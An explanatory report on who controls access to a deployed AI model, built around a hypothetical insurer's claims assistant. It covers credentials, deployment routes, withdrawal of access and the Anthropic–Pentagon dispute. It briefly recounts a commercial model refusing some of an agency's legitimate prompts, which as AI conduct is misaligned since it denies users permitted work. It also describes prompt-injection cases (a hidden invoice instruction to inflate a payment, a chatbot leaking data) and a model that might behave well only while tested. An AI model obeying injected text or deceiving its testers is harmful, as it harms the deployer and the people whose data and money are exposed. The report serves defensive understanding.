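# Who Controls Access to a Deployed AI Model: Dividing Cybersecurity Responsibility Between Developers and Deployers

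## What does it mean to control access to a deployed model?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a system and what they may do with it. A deployed AI model, meaning one that people or other programs use for real work, needs access control like any other software, but controlling access is more complicated for two reasons. First, one organisation usually builds the model and another runs it, so neither holds all the controls. Second, many models now work as agents that use software tools to search files, send messages or fill in forms, so access control has to cover what the model can reach as well as who can use it.

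A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without asking its developer. A company that wants to keep a say in how its model is used therefore tends to keep the weights on computers it controls or trusts. Some companies instead publish open-weight models, which anyone may download.

### The parties

The *developer* builds and trains the model. The *host* provides the computers that run it. The *application builder* writes the software around the model: the screen people type into, the connections to databases, and the system prompt, which is standing instructions the application gives the model before the user types anything. The *deployer* runs the model for its own purposes or for its customers. The *user* is the person typing, who may work for the deployer or be a member of the public.

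The names and number of these roles vary. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, calls the deployer the "System Operator" and uses "Developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model. It also adds a data custodian, who controls permissions on the data a system uses. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, defines eight roles, including separate ones for the company that trains a model, the one that serves its answers, and the one that supplies the computers it runs on.

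One organisation can hold several roles, so it is safer to assign duties by role than by company. A company that sells the public a chatbot built on its own model is the developer, the application builder and often the host. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model onto its own servers is the host and deployer, and if its staff retrain the model on hospital records, ETSI would count the hospital as a Developer too.

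### An insurer with 400 claims handlers

Suppose a health insurer gives its 400 claims handlers an assistant that runs on another company's model. When a handler opens a claim and types a request, the assistant reads the claim file, which holds the policy, doctors' letters, invoices and anything else the claimant has sent in. It can answer questions about the file and draft a payment. The insurer is the deployer and the handlers are the users. The developer, a cloud company or the insurer itself could host the model, and that choice changes who manages many of the controls.

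This use is already ambitious by the standards of official advice. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarises it as advice to deploy agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks, under strict privilege controls and human oversight. The agencies also warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Medical files are sensitive and payments are not low-risk, so an insurer that goes ahead anyway relies heavily on its access controls.

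### Credentials, permissions and logs

Authentication means checking who is asking. A handler logs in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. Authorisation comes afterwards and means deciding what that person may do. Two handlers can both log in even if only one is allowed to open the fraud team's files.

Programs also have to authenticate. The insurer's application has to show the host that its requests come from a paying customer, and it commonly does so with an API key, a long string of characters sent with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another.) If the application uses a single key for all 400 handlers, the host sees one customer and cannot tell one handler from another, or a handler from a thief who has copied the key. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on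 digital identity at the US standards agency NIST, argue in NIST's *Back to the Future* that a static API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that holds it can use it to call the API. They add that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Least privilege is a long-established rule for granting permissions. Under NIST's glossary entry, *least privilege*, a system restricts the privileges of users, and of "processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum their assigned tasks require. The assistant is one of these processes. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a person, since someone who handles dental claims needs access to dental claims. It is harder to apply to an agent, which works out its own steps from a loose request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues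 (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent when its deployer cannot fully predict the actions it will need, and they leave the question open. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

A log is a record of who did what, and when. ETSI requires deployers to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show that they met their security obligations. How much to record is a matter of judgement. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that a deployer may need to log the model's full input and output as well as every use of a tool, partly because attackers usually need several tries and failed calls can reveal them early. At the insurer, though,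 such a log would hold medical details from every file the assistant had opened. The insurer would then have a second copy of the sensitive data and would have to decide who may read that too.

Logs are also only as useful as the credentials they record. If a team of handlers shares one login, the log can link a bad payment to the team but not to an individual.

### The six access decisions

Control over a deployed model consists of six decisions. Someone makes each of them for the insurer's assistant, even if only by leaving an initial setting unchanged.

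| Access decision | What it means for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Whether all 400 handlers may use it or only those with training; whether temporary staff, contractors and other programs may; what proof of identity they give |
| What they may do | Whether a handler may only ask questions or may also have payments drafted, and up to what amount |
| Who may change the model or its instructions | Who may edit the system prompt, move to a newer version of the model, or retrain it on old claims |
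| What the model may reach | Whether it can open one claim at a time or the whole archive; whether it can use the payment system, email or the web |
| Who sees the logs | Which managers, security staff and outside companies may read what handlers typed and what the assistant answered |
| Who can withdraw access | Who can close one handler's account, cancel the API key or stop the assistant altogether, and how quickly |

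One new sentence in the system prompt can change how the assistant treats claims for all 400 handlers at once, without changing any account or permission. Control over instructions is easy to overlook because it looks like editing text. ETSI, which defines "developers" broadly, recommends that they keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration.

How easily someone can withdraw access depends on choices made much earlier. If the application runs on one API key and the key leaks, cancelling it shuts out all 400 handlers along with the thief, so whoever has to decide on a busy Monday has a reason to hesitate. With separate keys for separate offices or tasks, the same person could act at once and stop only part of the work.

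### Access to the model and access by the model

Admitting a handler is a decision about access *to* the model, while letting the assistant open the claims archive is a decision about access *by* the model. The two are easy to confuse because a single request triggers both, but different systems enforce them, and these often belong to different organisations. Whoever runs the entry point to the model checks the callers, and whoever administers the files and tools grants permissions on them. For example, a developer that hosts its own model can turn a customer away, but it doesn't control which folders the customer's database administrator opens to the assistant.

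Controlling access by the model also means deciding whose identity the assistant uses when it opens a file. If it uses the handler's login, it can do everything the handler can do, and nobody reading the log later can tell the person's actions from the software's. If the insurer instead gives it one service account with rights to every claim, a dental handler can ask about a psychiatric claim that the handler could not have opened, and the assistant can answer. Fisher and Galluzzo prefer to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, which the organisation ties to the user or system operating the agent.

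Booth and colleagues point out a gap that remains even under that arrangement. An agent can combine data from many places, and a user who is allowed to see each piece is not necessarily allowed to see the combined result. For example, a handler may be allowed to open thirty files one by one, but not to see a list of every policyholder among the thirty with a particular diagnosis.

The six agencies treat agents' access as a main source of risk. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports their concern that overly broad permissions and weak identity management lead to compromised privileges, identity spoofing and "scope creep", in which an agent's permissions gradually grow beyond its original job.

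### Design and deployment

The developer and the deployer act at different times and with different knowledge. The developer trains the model without knowing that a health insurer will use it, that the users will be claims handlers, or that the files will contain medical letters, so it has to prepare the model for many possible jobs. The insurer knows its staff, its data and the job in detail, but it gets the model after training has finished and cannot change that training.

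Much of the practical difficulty is passing knowledge between developers and deployers. ETSI's standard, which covers five phases from design to end of life, has several provisions for this. Developers must tell deployers about any security threat they find but cannot resolve, so that deployers can account for it in their own analysis, and deployers must in turn tell users. Developers should share their test findings. Deployers must test the system before using it, with the developer's support.

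Design and deployment can overlap. A developer that keeps updating its model is still designing it after the insurer has gone live, so an assistant that behaved well in March may behave differently on a new version in June. ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it afresh, and should help deployers prepare, for instance by giving them preview access. Deployers sometimes do some of the design too. The insurer might write the system prompt or pay for extra training on its old claims, which adjusts the finished model but gives the insurer no control over the original training.

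### What the cloud industry worked out, and where it strains

Businesses have shared responsibility for security with suppliers since they began renting computing from cloud companies, and the cloud industry has a standard way to describe the split. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what it puts there, including its data and the permissions on it. The exact division depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine also has to patch its operating system and configure its firewall, while one who rents storage leaves the operating system to Amazon but still decides who may open the files.

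Microsoft has applied the idea to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and how people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. That works well for much of the insurer's case, because a contract can list who guards the servers, who maintains the application, and who closes the accounts of handlers who leave.

The scheme depends on an unstated assumption that stored contents do not alter the service that holds them. The contents of a letter in a storage account cannot change how the storage works, so Amazon can take responsibility for the storage without reading the letter. This assumption weakens as soon as a user types something into a language model. Microsoft observes that user input now strongly influences the output, whereas the application's designers used to have that influence.

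The distinction between security "of" and security "in" a system fails altogether when the model reads text from outsiders. David C explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so a model may follow a command it finds in a document. This is known as prompt injection. Suppose a claimant sends the insurer an invoice with an instruction in tiny print to draft a payment for ten times the amount, and the assistant complies. The handler logged in correctly, the servers ran as they should, and the assistant had permission both to read the file and to draft a payment. Yet a person with no account has influenced what the insurer may pay. The invoice was the insurer's data, the model that obeyed it was the developer's, and the application builder connected the two, so it is not obvious whether the fault belongs under "of" or "in".

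CoSAI works through a similar case, in which an injected prompt makes a customer chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. It holds the model's developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses, the cloud platform for isolating customers from one another, the application builder for checking inputs and limiting data access, and the deployer for classifying the data and planning for incidents. CoSAI's rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so it divides the failure into four parts and identifies what each party has to repair. It leaves the question of how much of the loss each party should bear to regulation and contracts.

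David C calls a language model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that holds privileges and that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. In David C's view, no product will remove this weakness, so system designers should limit what the model can do by ordinary, non-AI means. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This rule would be a serious constraint for the insurer, because claimants write part of almost every claim file and may not draft payments. On a strict reading, the assistant would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened a file, which is when handlers want to use it. The insurer could separate the steps, so that a handler enters the amount and the payee before any payment tool runs,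 or it could leave the tool available and accept a risk that no setting on a handler's account will remove.

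## Who holds each control when a model is rented, hosted or run in-house?

The insurer can get the model behind its claims assistant in five ways. It can buy a finished application, call the model through the developer's own API, call it through a cloud company, install a closed model on a network with no outside connection, or download an open-weight model. The handlers might see the same screen in every case, but the options differ in whose computers hold the weights. That matters because whoever runs those computers can usually read the requests, refuse them or stop answering.

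Control can be technical or contractual. A company has technical control when it can do something itself, such as disabling a key, and contractual control when another party has promised to follow its terms, such as a ban on using the model in weapons. A developer can write strict terms for a customer whose use it cannot see. It may also have the technical ability to cut off a customer that its contract obliges it to serve.

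### A finished application

An insurer that buys a ready-made claims assistant has the least control over the model. The supplier, which may be the model's developer or a software company that rents the model from the developer, writes the system prompt and decides when to move to a new version. The insurer's administrator decides which claims handlers get accounts and assigns each a role, but only from those the supplier has built. If the product offers only "user" and "administrator", the insurer cannot let a trainee ask questions without also letting them draft payments.

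The two companies share control over what the assistant can reach. The supplier decides which connections to offer, such as those to a document archive or a payment system, and the insurer decides whether to switch them on and what permissions to give the account behind each one. The insurer is safer limiting access through those permissions. If it instead uses an account that can read every claim and relies on a setting in the supplier's product to show one claim at a time, an error at the supplier could expose the whole archive.

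The supplier also keeps the logs, and the insurer sees only what the product displays or exports. If the supplier rents its model, the handlers' requests also go to a company that the insurer may have no contract with. That company can also cut off the supplier, and the insurer would then lose its assistant because of a dispute it had no part in.

### The developer's own API

Here the insurer writes the application, or hires someone to, and sends requests to the developer's computers. It now controls the system prompt, the permissions of each handler and the tools the assistant can use. The developer decides whether to accept the insurer as a customer, which versions of the model to offer and how long to keep each one running.

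Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can act on it. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic. The lawsuit concerned military use of the model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a policy that rules out certain uses. The training goes wherever the weights go, and the policy binds whoever has agreed to it. But the real-time safeguards protect against misuse only where somebody runs them, and the developer learns of an alert only if the results come back to it.

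These protections can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The insurer could have the same problem if its handlers asked detailed questions about a poisoning or an overdose. It could reword its system prompt, but only the developer could change the training or the filters.

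Both companies can hold logs on this route. The insurer records what its application does, including which handler made each request, while the developer can record the requests it receives and the answers it returns. The developer's terms determine how long it keeps its logs and which of its staff may read them. The insurer cannot inspect the developer's machines to check that it follows those terms.

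### A model sold through a cloud host

Many organisations would rather buy a model from the cloud company that already stores their data. The developer supplies the model, and the cloud company sells access to it. The insurer gets its account, keys and bill from the cloud company, and the insurer's administrators can use the permission system they already know to decide which of their programs may call the model.

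Whether the developer can see the insurer's prompts depends on whose machines process the request and on what the cloud company has agreed to pass back. If the cloud company runs the weights on its own machines and returns nothing, the developer sees none of the prompts. If it forwards each request to the developer, the developer can see as much as it would through its own API. A host might also share only requests that look like abuse. One cloud catalogue can include models under different arrangements, so the insurer can't rely on the model's name and has to check the terms for the particular model it plans to use. It also has to ask what the host's own staff may read.

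This route makes it harder for the developer to act quickly. If the cloud company holds the weights, the developer has to ask it to block a customer or withdraw a version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises developers to keep a record of who can reach each model, where it runs and which other parties have full access to it. Without that record, a developer could switch off a dangerous model on its own service and forget that a partner was still selling it.

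### A closed model on an isolated network

Some customers, especially military and intelligence agencies, do not want their requests to leave their own networks. A developer can supply a closed model to such a customer, or to its contractor, to run on computers the developer cannot access. The developer still owns the model, and the licence can forbid copying or particular uses.

The customer makes most access decisions. Itself or through contractors, it decides who can use the model, writes the instructions, connects the tools and keeps the logs. It can also switch the model off. The developer decides how to train the model before handing it over, and whether to supply another later.

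Anthropic's arrangement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how little else the developer may control. The department uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block a prompt or change the model's behaviour. This kind of safeguard lets Anthropic intervene in its commercial product, but on the isolated network it only produces a record for someone else to read.

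### An open-weight model

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it makes all six access decisions. It can also retrain the model, and may weaken or remove the refusals the developer trained into it. The developer may prohibit some uses in a licence, but it cannot see whether the insurer complies.

The insurer must also do the work that a host would otherwise do, starting with checking who is sending requests. A program that runs a model typically answers requests sent to a network address. If its makers expected it to run on one person's computer, it may not require a password. Suppose an engineer at the insurer opens the server to the internet so that handlers can use it from home. Strangers can find it by sending a short request to many internet addresses and seeing which ones answer. They can then run their own work at the insurer's expense, and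 if the server stores conversations or can call tools, they may get at claims data too. The insurer can't cancel a key to keep them out, because the server never required one. It has to put a login in front of the server or take it off the internet.

### The five routes compared

The deployer's share of the decisions grows from left to right in this table, along with the work it has to do.

| Access decision | Finished application | Developer's own API | Cloud host | Isolated network | Open-weight model |
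|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Supplier accepts the deployer; deployer admits users | Developer accepts the deployer; deployer admits users | Host accepts the deployer, on terms agreed with the developer; deployer admits users | Deployer | Deployer |
| What they may do | Deployer, within the roles the supplier built | Deployer, within the developer's filters and terms | Deployer, within the host's and developer's filters and terms | Deployer, within the contract | Deployer, within the licence |
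| Who may change the model or its instructions | Supplier, apart from settings it leaves to the deployer | Deployer writes instructions; developer changes versions | Deployer writes instructions; developer and host change versions | Deployer writes instructions and installs versions; developer trains them | Deployer |
| What the model may reach | Deployer, through connections the supplier built | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
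| Who sees the logs | Supplier; deployer sees what the product shows | Deployer and developer, each for its own systems | Deployer and host; developer if the arrangement allows | Deployer and its contractors | Deployer |
| Who can withdraw access | Deployer, supplier, or a developer behind the supplier | Deployer or developer | Deployer or host; developer usually through the host | Deployer; developer can only withhold later versions | Deployer, for its own copy |

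### How withdrawal works

Suppose the insurer calls the model through the developer's API and finds that someone has copied one of its keys. The narrowest remedy is to revoke that key. An administrator marks it as invalid, and the developer's servers, which check the key on each request, reject the next one that carries it. The insurer's other keys continue to work. Revocation cannot recover anything the thief has taken, and it does not keep the thief out if they have used an administrator's account to create a second key.

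Suspending the account goes further, because the developer then rejects every request from the insurer, whichever key comes with it. The developer might do this if it suspects the insurer itself of misuse or cannot tell which keys are safe. All 400 handlers lose the assistant, including those who did nothing wrong. A malicious customer may try to return under another name, so suspension works better where the developer has checked who its customers are.

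The developer can also retire a version of the model, removing it from its service for every customer. Applications that request that version then get an error or have to switch to a replacement. This makes sense when the fault lies in the model and affects every customer, but it is the most disruptive of these steps because every customer has to retest its application on the replacement. If a cloud company hosts the weights, that company has to retire its copy too.

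All of these steps work because requests reach the weights through a computer that someone other than the person asking controls. When the insurer runs a downloaded copy, its own server reads the weights from disk and calculates the answer, so the developer receives no request that it could refuse. The developer can delete the file from its website to stop new downloads from there, but people who already have the file can keep using it and pass it to others. The same is true of stolen weights.

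Deployers can withdraw access too. A government agency can block a model within hours, but replacing it in software that depends on it takes far longer. On Friday 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models in its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Defense gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, and contractors had to comply as well.

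### The 2023 argument for keeping control

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their report to persuade developers of the most capable models to keep the power to restrict those models after release. They were concerned about catastrophes, which they loosely defined as events such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

O'Brien and colleagues expected pre-release tests to miss some dangers, because the tests were immature and because some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A model can also become more capable after testing, for example when outsiders connect it to new tools or find a way to run it as an agent that works through long tasks alone. A developer that discovers a danger after release can respond only if it still controls access.

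Developers can choose from a range of "deployment corrections", so they don't have to either do nothing or shut a model down. A developer can block particular users or admit only those on an approved list. It can limit how many requests a customer sends in an hour, or switch off features such as retraining and long inputs. It can also filter answers, prohibit high-stakes uses, or withdraw the model altogether.

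One of their invented scenarios shows how a developer might combine these controls. A company raises the number of requests customers may make per hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except certain customers, such as emergency services, which it can exempt only because it approved them before the crisis.

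O'Brien and colleagues also recognized why developers might hesitate to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Withdrawing a model that runs inside hospitals or power companies would be much harder, and customers might leave for a less cautious competitor. The report therefore recommends that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, arrange fallback systems, and make exceptions to their uptime guarantees so that financial penalties don't push them to restore a dangerous model too soon. The insurer could prepare for a withdrawal by asking what notice it would get and making sure that handlers could still process claims by hand.

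The case rests mainly on reasoning, comparisons with cybersecurity and hypothetical scenarios, since there was little experience to draw on in 2023. The authors limited their argument to models that customers reach through an interface, and accepted that the restrictions are largely unenforceable on open-source models. They also said there were good reasons to give outsiders deeper access, and urged developers to look for ways to do this without releasing the weights.

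Developers have since followed the advice for some customers but not others. The safeguards on commercial Claude, which can intervene while someone is using the model, resemble the restrictions in the report. But Anthropic kept none of these powers over the copy of Claude it supplied to the Department of Defense. Department officials still came to suspect that it had kept them, and treated that possibility as a threat to national security.

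### The Pentagon's fear of interference

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense allowed more uses than the commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

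On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation, which comes from laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage and spying, shut Anthropic out of defence contracts.

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, gave the reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this episode raised doubts about whether the company would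 disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### Could Anthropic interfere?

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 22 April, it addressed the technical question in one of them, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) flatly denies that the company can see, disable or alter Claude once it is running in the department's classified systems. Anthropic said it could influence the model only before deployment, and that the government tested every version before using it.

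In the other court, Judge Lin accepted this account on 27 August, finding that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely dropped the claim about backdoors. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

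On the evidence before the court, this settles whether Anthropic could access a model already in use. It does not rule out that Anthropic trained unwanted behaviour into the model beforehand. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Their concern is reasonable because testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same difficulty arises with every developer's model, so it does not explain why the department singled out Anthropic. Lin also noted that the government's evidence did not address why the department's own tests would fail to find hidden biases.

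The D.C. Circuit judges were more interested in later versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that at the 19 May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a kill switch, because the department would soon need a newer model anyway and AI three months later would be "totally different". Katsas developed this point in the majority opinion of 25 September. Anthropic had denied having a kill switch, and Bot Mutiny quotes the court's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

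Both courts' accounts of the technology can be true, because Anthropic has no control over the copy of Claude the department is running but a great deal over the next version it will want. The department can reject a new version that fails its tests and keep the old one, but it cannot make a better Claude itself. An isolated network protects a customer from sudden interference, but the customer still depends on its supplier. The insurer would be in the same position if it installed a closed model on its own servers and a year later competitors had something much better.

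### May Anthropic set terms?

The dispute began with a disagreement about the contract. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of any breach from someone else. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version.

Hegseth nonetheless accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Michael similarly claimed that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. Having to call in the middle of an operation would be a real burden for a military customer, but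 the burden would be contractual, because the deployed model would have answered the same prompts whether or not anyone called.

Neither side disputed that the department could refuse these terms and buy from another company. Anthropic said so in its brief, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could also label Anthropic a security risk.

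The two courts answered that question under different laws. Lin ruled on a designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a procurement law covering the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. As evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, Lin cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

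The D.C. Circuit dealt with a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that this did not require a bad motive, writing in a passage Bot Mutiny quotes that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

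Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The warning is persuasive because every developer shapes its models through training. If doing that openly can count as manipulation, a developer's protection depends largely on the government not wanting to use the law against it.

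Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael announced a week after Lin's ruling that the designation still stood. The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation made under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

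### Open weights from a distrusted developer

A company that downloads an open-weight model may also fear interference from the model's developer, for example if the company is American and the developer Chinese. Much as with Claude on the Pentagon's network, the developer cannot read the prompts or switch off the model when the company runs the weights on its own servers, unless other software on those servers gives the developer access. But the developer chooses how to train the model, and the company may not be able to detect everything that training has put there. Unlike the Pentagon, the company can retrain the model itself. It would lose that advantage, and much of its privacy, if it used the same model through an API hosted by the Chinese developer.

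An open-weight model is also harder to withdraw from use than a hosted one. A regulator could order one company to turn off a hosted model. With open weights, each business would have to find and replace every copy it uses, including any built into its suppliers' software.

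## What can the developer secure in design, and where does its reach end?

A developer can protect the weights, give customers tools for managing their accounts, train the model to prioritize some instructions over others, filter its inputs and outputs, and warn customers about weaknesses that remain unfixed. The health insurer benefits from all of these measures and could not build some of them itself. But none of them can determine whether a particular claims handler may open a particular claim.

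### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a usable copy of a model's weights can avoid every safeguard that the developer runs on its own servers. ETSI requires developers to apply proportionate protections to weights that could be confidential, and to keep development and tuning in separate environments that follow least privilege. The danger can also come from insiders, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the barriers around the company's internal use of its models.

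An attacker can also try to work out how a model behaves, or what data it was trained on, by sending it many questions and studying the answers. ETSI's remedies are to limit how fast customers can query the model and to check that its answers don't reveal non-public details.

When the developer hands over model files, ETSI requires it to help the recipient confirm that they are genuine by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, for each component. An insurer that downloads an open-weight model can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare it with the published one. If they differ, somebody has altered the file or the download has failed. Matching hashes show that the insurer has the file the developer released, though that file may still have flaws from training.

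Guarding the weights stops people from stealing the model, but it doesn't limit what customers do with the model through normal access. Where a cloud host or contractor holds a copy, guarding the weights also depends on that company's staff.

### Keys, logins and limits

A developer that sells access through an API can build features that make a stolen credential less useful. An expiring key stops working on a set date, so a thief who later finds it in an old configuration file can't use it. A narrowly scoped key works only for certain functions. The insurer might give its claims application a key that can request answers but cannot retrain the model or create more keys. Neither feature stops a thief from using a current key for what it allows. The key's scope also applies only within the developer's service. If the assistant calls the payment system, it uses a different credential, whose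 permissions the insurer sets.

Single sign-on lets handlers log in to a finished application through their employer's identity system instead of with a separate password. The application relies on that system to confirm that they are current staff. When the insurer closes someone's account, that person can no longer log in to the assistant, although a session that is already open may last a while longer. An API key that a departing engineer copied will also keep working until someone revokes it, because the key belongs to the application, not the engineer.

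Spending caps and rate limits restrict volume. A cap stops a thief from running up an enormous bill, and a rate limit slows anyone testing thousands of variations of an attack. They are little help against a thief who wants one psychiatric report, since reading it might cost a few cents. They also do nothing about a dishonest claimant who has no account, because the claimant's letter reaches the model inside an ordinary request from a handler who is well within every limit.

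### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

When a handler asks the assistant to summarise a claim, the application combines the system prompt, the handler's request and the text of the claim file into one long input. These parts can conflict if, for example, the system prompt forbids payments to new bank accounts but a letter in the file contains a request for one.

Developers train models to resolve such conflicts by rank. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then any text the model retrieves from files, websites or tools. A developer can create many examples in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. After enough training, the model will usually keep to the system prompt when a user argues against it, and treat a command in a letter as part of the letter's content rather than as an instruction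 to follow.

The model learns a tendency to follow this ranking, but nothing in its architecture enforces it. A language model turns its whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The application can mark where the claim letter begins and ends, and Microsoft found that certain ways of marking data make injection harder. But the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them along with the rest of the input. David C describes marking, training and detection as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The model can therefore still follow a sentence in a claim letter if the sentence's wording and context make it look enough like an instruction.

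### Where the SQL comparison fails

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. Suppose the insurer's website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the policy number box. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the command and might get the whole customer table back.

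Both attacks work because a system treats data from an outsider as an instruction. A claimant who hides a command in an invoice has no account with the assistant, just as the website visitor has no database login.

The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it. The command is already fixed, so nothing in the value can change it. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The application can label the letter as data, but the model processes the label, the letter and the instructions through the same process of prediction.

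David C worries that engineers who know SQL injection will assume that prompt injection also has a complete fix. Attackers began using SQL injection in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Businesses are now building language models into their software at a similar stage of understanding, but prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection.

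### Why obedience is not authorisation

Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly could not verify that the person giving them was authorised to do so. Suppose a handler with a limit of €1,000 types that a supervisor has approved €5,000. The handler's instructions rank above the claim letter, which favours complying, but the model can assess only whether the statement is plausible. An authorisation check in the payment system instead looks up the handler's limit in a record that the handler cannot edit, so the wording of the request does not affect the result.

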